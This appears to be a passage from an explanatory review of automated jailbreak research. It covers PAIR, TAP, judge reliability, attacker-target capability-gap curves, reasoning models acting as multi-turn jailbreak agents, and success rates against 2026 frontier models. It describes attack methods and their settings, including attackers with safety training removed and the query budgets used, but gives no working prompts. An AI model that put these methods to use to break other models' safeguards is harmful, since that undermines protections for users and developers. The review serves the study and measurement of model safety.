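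Chouldechova and colleagues make the same point with their own experiment. They repeated each of 160 requests 50 times on Llama 2 at a high temperature and got at least one apparent success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% in the study that supplied the requests. The two studies used different judges, and both figures may be inflated because some requests were so mild that answering them broke no reasonable policy. The objection about repetition applies less to the original PAIR and TAP experiments, which mostly ran their targets at temperature zero, where repeating a request should gain nothing.

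### When are two success rates comparable?

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and the measurements are valid. A rate based on one reply per goal isn't comparable to one that counts a goal as achieved if any of 90 replies succeeds, even if both papers call it the attack success rate.

Using the same judge isn't enough to meet the second condition. In one of their examples, two models have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. For one model, it recognises 90% of jailbreaks and wrongly counts 30% of harmless replies as jailbreaks. For the other, the figures are 76% and 16%. The reported success rates are then 60% and 46%, although the models are equally safe. The same problem can distort comparisons between attacks, and TAP's human regrading seems to be an example.

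*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) also found large judge errors. It compared judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels on replies from four open models under several attacks, including PAIR. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four widely used judges were on average only slightly better than chance. One of them was the HarmBench classifier that Panfilov and colleagues used for their final grading, so the same doubt applies to their success rates.

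This result covers only replies that another judge, a fine-tuned StrongREJECT model, had already marked as harmful. That selection left out the easy refusals and concentrated the cases that could fool a judge, so the result doesn't show that judges are no better than chance on all replies. Human labellers rated 5,205 of the 6,642 replies harmless, or 78%, so a high StrongREJECT score doesn't guarantee a real jailbreak either. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies, but its description of the scores supports these counts.)

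### Would the answers work?

Even a perfect judge of compliance wouldn't measure how useful a jailbreak is. The StrongREJECT criteria reward a reply for being specific and convincing, but it can be both and still be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* instructed its labellers to judge whether the model complied, so malicious code that wouldn't run could still count as harmful.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that help with a harmful activity may need to be correct to be useful, while a harassing message can do harm whether or not it is accurate. AdvBench contains both kinds of request, and the success rates for PAIR and TAP weight them equally.

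## What happens when the attacker or the target is a stronger model?

More capable attackers generally find more jailbreaks, and more capable targets are generally harder to jailbreak. But a weaker attacker can still succeed. In 2026, TAP found jailbreaks for 5% to 9% of goals on three Anthropic models, using open attacker models small enough to run on a tester's own hardware.

### Which model should attack?

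Chao and colleagues compared three attackers for PAIR, with Vicuna as the target and the 100 JailbreakBench goals.

| Attacker | Parameters | Success rate | Average queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 56 billion | 88% | 10.0 |
| Vicuna | 13 billion | 78% | 20.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | 69% | 28.6 |

GPT-3.5, the largest attacker model, did worst, and Chao and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, it had more safety training than the two open models, and a model trained to avoid harmful content is less likely to help with red teaming. Second, PAIR can only use the attacker's note and new prompt if they are in a fixed structure, which Chao and colleagues found easier to enforce with open models.

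The PAIR researchers didn't test the two explanations separately, which would have meant counting how often GPT-3.5 refused and how often it broke the format. The smaller differences between attackers may be noise, since Mixtral scored 93% against Vicuna in another test in the same paper, instead of 88%. The 19-point gap between Mixtral and GPT-3.5 is hard to attribute to chance. Neither suggested reason for it has much to do with how capable the attacker is.

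### The capability gap

To study capability itself, Panfilov and colleagues used attackers whose safety training had been removed, so refusals were less likely to hide differences in ability. Their experiment covered over 600 pairs of attacker and target, with 29 different targets. They ran four attacks, including PAIR and TAP, on 50 HarmBench goals, with up to 25 attempts per goal. (An earlier version of the paper, *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, covered more than 500 pairs. The later title has "trends" in place of "laws".)

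They wanted to know what happens when red-teaming becomes a weak-to-strong problem, meaning that the target is more capable than whoever is attacking it. As a measure of capability they took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from physics to law. They converted each score p, written as a fraction, to a logit:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The capability gap δ is the attacker's logit minus the target's, so it is positive when the attacker is more capable than the target. Logits stretch the ends of the scale, so raising accuracy from 90% to 95%, which halves a model's errors, counts for much more than raising it from 50% to 55%.

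Panfilov and colleagues found that success rises with the gap along a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens out near 0% and 100%. Their median fit has a slope of 1.73 and an intercept of −0.79:

predicted success rate = 1 / (1 + e^−(1.73δ − 0.79))

If an attacker scores 89.8% and its target scores 95%, the logits of their scores are 2.18 and 2.94, so the gap is −0.77. Multiplying the gap by 1.73 and subtracting 0.79 gives −2.12, which converts to a predicted success rate of 11%. The table shows three other pairs.

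| Attacker's score | Target's score | Capability gap | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79% | 70% | +0.48 | 51% |
| 70% | 70% | 0 | 31% |
| 50% | 55.2% | −0.21 | 24% |
| 89.8% | 95% | −0.77 | 11% |

When the attacker and target are equally capable, the success rate is 31%, so an attacker needs a clear advantage to reach 50%. The raw scores differ by 5.2 points in both of the last two rows, but the predicted success rate is less than half as high for the pair near the top of the scale.

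The 89.8% figure is also the usual estimate of human experts' score on MMLU, the easier exam on which MMLU-Pro is based. The last row is therefore a rough guess at how a human attacker would do against a future model. Panfilov and colleagues expect human red teamers to become less effective as models improve. Attacker models will improve too, so a model that is safe from today's open attackers may not be safe from next year's.

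### How far does the curve reach?

Exam scores measure skill at jailbreaking only indirectly. Panfilov and colleagues found that attackers' success correlated with their scores on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro, which makes some sense if jailbreaking is mostly persuasion. But models that do well in psychology tend to do well in other subjects too, so the correlation doesn't show that social-science knowledge itself makes a model a better attacker.

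The score is an even weaker measure of a target's safety training. Early Llama models were outliers. In the original experiments, PAIR and TAP had great trouble with Llama 2, although it was not an especially capable model. Developers have been putting more work into safety while making their models more capable, so some of the apparent effect of a target's capability on the rest of the curve could come from its safety training. Because the experiment compares existing models, it can't fully separate the two.

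The 11% prediction is also an extrapolation, because no model scored 95% on MMLU-Pro when Panfilov and colleagues did this work. Small errors in the score matter more at such high scores. If the target's true score were 96%, the prediction would fall from 11% to 7%, and a few faulty exam questions could cause that one-point difference. The number for human attackers is even less reliable, because it comes from a different exam and nobody has shown that people's exam scores predict their success at jailbreaking as models' scores seem to.

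The attack matters as well as the model. TAP outperformed PAIR at larger capability gaps, so a single curve can't describe every method.

### Reasoning models in conversation

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, tested a simpler setup. Their attackers were four reasoning models, which plan in a private scratchpad before writing each message: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. Each attacker received its instructions once, in a system prompt, and then held ten-turn conversations with nine target models, trying to get them to comply with 70 harmful requests.

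Unlike PAIR's target, these targets kept the whole conversation in their input, so an attacker could build on earlier answers. PAIR's attacker can replace the entire scenario, so Hagendorff and colleagues understate its abilities when they say that PAIR can only make "lexical tweaks" to one prompt.

Three judge models scored each reply from 0 to 5. Only a 5 counted as a jailbreak, and it required detailed guidance that a layperson could follow. Hagendorff and colleagues report an overall success rate of 97.14%, meaning that 68 of the 70 requests succeeded in at least one pairing of attacker and target. There were 36 pairings with ten turns each, so each request had up to 360 chances to succeed.

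The results for individual targets, still pooled over all four attackers, vary enormously.

| Target | Requests with at least one jailbreak |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% |
| Qwen3 30B | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 61% |
| o4-mini | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.86% |

The figure for Claude 4 Sonnet is two requests out of 70. A developer choosing between these models would learn almost nothing from the 97%. Single replies also succeeded far less often. The top score was most common in the cybercrime category, where 7.9% of replies got it, compared with 2.3% in the drugs category.

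Attackers differed almost as much. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 90% of requests against at least one target, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71% and Qwen3 235B on only 13%. Qwen3 often revealed its plan to the target, and sometimes confused the roles and tried to prevent the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes refused to continue after succeeding. These attackers still had their safety training, unlike those in Panfilov and colleagues' experiment, so the ranking reflects both how able and how willing each model was to jailbreak the targets, much as PAIR's comparison of Mixtral and GPT-3.5 did.

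As a control, Hagendorff and colleagues sent the requests directly to the targets. DeepSeek-V3 did worst, giving top-scoring answers to three of the 70 requests (4.3%). The conversations clearly helped the attackers, but the control gave each target one message per request, while the main experiment gave it 40 across the four attackers. The study also didn't test attackers that don't reason, or the same attackers limited to single prompts. The experiment therefore shows that off-the-shelf reasoning models could jailbreak many models of 2025, but not how much of that came from the reasoning and how much from the longer conversations.

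Hagendorff and colleagues call the wider danger "alignment regression", in which each generation of stronger models could be used to break the safety training of earlier ones. Claude 4 Sonnet's result suggests this is not inevitable, at least when the target is from the same generation as the attacker.

### PAIR and TAP on models from 2026

Testers outside the AI companies still use both algorithms, now from ready-made toolkits. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with HackAgent, an open-source toolkit from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. The test had 7,826 goals in ten categories. The attackers were open Qwen models without safety training. One with 32 billion parameters attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a newer one with 27 billion attacked Fable 5.1.

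A reply counted as a jailbreak only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated it harmful.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAIR (some goals only) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| One persuasive rewrite, no feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed templates and encodings | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

PAIR and TAP did far better than fixed templates, which have almost stopped working on these models. Most of the benefit came early. About half of TAP's successes against the two Fable models came in the first round, before the attacker had read any replies. Chao and colleagues saw much the same pattern with PAIR three years earlier.

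These rates are much lower than TAP's 90% on GPT-4, but the difference isn't a clean measure of progress in safety, because Franco used a smaller version of TAP and far stricter judging. The smaller tree had a branching factor of 3, a width of 4 and a depth of 3. Calculated as before, that allows at most 3 + 9 + 12 = 24 queries per goal, compared with 340 in the original.

That strictness affected PAIR most. On Opus 4.8, the panel confirmed only 15.5% of the replies that the scorer had flagged during the attack. Since the panel confirmed 333 jailbreaks, the scorer must have flagged replies for about 2,150 of the 4,346 goals. A researcher who trusted the scorer would have reported a success rate of 49% instead of 7.66%. The true rate may be higher than 7.66%, though, because the scorer's false alarms ended searches early and the panel never saw jailbreaks that the scorer missed.

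The measured success rates depend heavily on how many of the five judges must agree. Requiring all five would lower the combined rate for TAP and the persuasive rewrites from 5.76% to 1.37% on Opus 4.8, from 2.72% to 0.82% on Fable 5, and from 8.19% to 4.11% on Fable 5.1. Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed only 20% of the flagged replies, while the other four judges each confirmed between 58% and 67%. Nobody has checked a large sample by hand.

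### PAIR against TAP again

TAP's overall rates are slightly higher than PAIR's in Franco's test, but PAIR covered only part of the list of goals. A software fault stopped its run on Fable 5 about halfway through. In the three categories where both attacks clearly covered every goal in the Fable 5 test (social harms, privacy and physical safety), PAIR found 156 jailbreaks and TAP found 117. TAP usually does better than PAIR, but Tseng and colleagues also found PAIR ahead on two small open models.

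The query limits offer a simple explanation. Franco allowed PAIR eight streams of twelve rounds, or 96 queries per goal, four times TAP's maximum. Running PAIR on all 7,826 goals could have taken about 750,000 queries to a commercial model. PAIR's low cost per goal was one of its main attractions in 2023, but it doesn't help much with a list this long, and Franco gave up on running PAIR against Fable 5.1 because of the expense.

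### Is the newer model always safer?

TAP succeeded more often on Fable 5.1 than on its predecessor, Fable 5. Part of the difference comes from how often each model answered, since an empty reply can't be a jailbreak. Across the TAP and persuasion tests combined, Fable 5 returned a non-empty reply to 56.1% of attempts, Fable 5.1 to 76.4% and Opus 4.8 to 91.0%. When Franco counted only the attempts that got an answer, TAP's success rates were much closer, at 9.7% for Fable 5, 10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1.

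This correction explains why the rates differ, but Fable 5's lower rate is still real. For safety, giving no answer is a perfectly good response to a harmful request. It would be a problem if the model also gave no answer to harmless requests, but Franco didn't measure that.

The models also had different weak points. TAP succeeded on 11.4% of cybersecurity goals against Opus 4.8, but on only 0.6% against Fable 5 and 1.1% against Fable 5.1. For goals involving social harms such as harassment, Fable 5.1 had the highest rate, 13.9%, compared with about 8% for each of the others. A single capability score for each target couldn't predict this pattern.

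The change of attacker makes the two Fable models harder to compare. Panfilov and colleagues' results suggest that a more capable attacker would raise the success rate even if the target stayed the same. Franco argues that this can't be the whole explanation, because a better attacker should help every method about equally, and the persuasive rewrites improved far more than TAP did. The assumption that every method would benefit about equally is doubtful, because a method with only one attempt depends entirely on the attacker's first draft, while TAP can recover from a poor one. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco hasn't done so.
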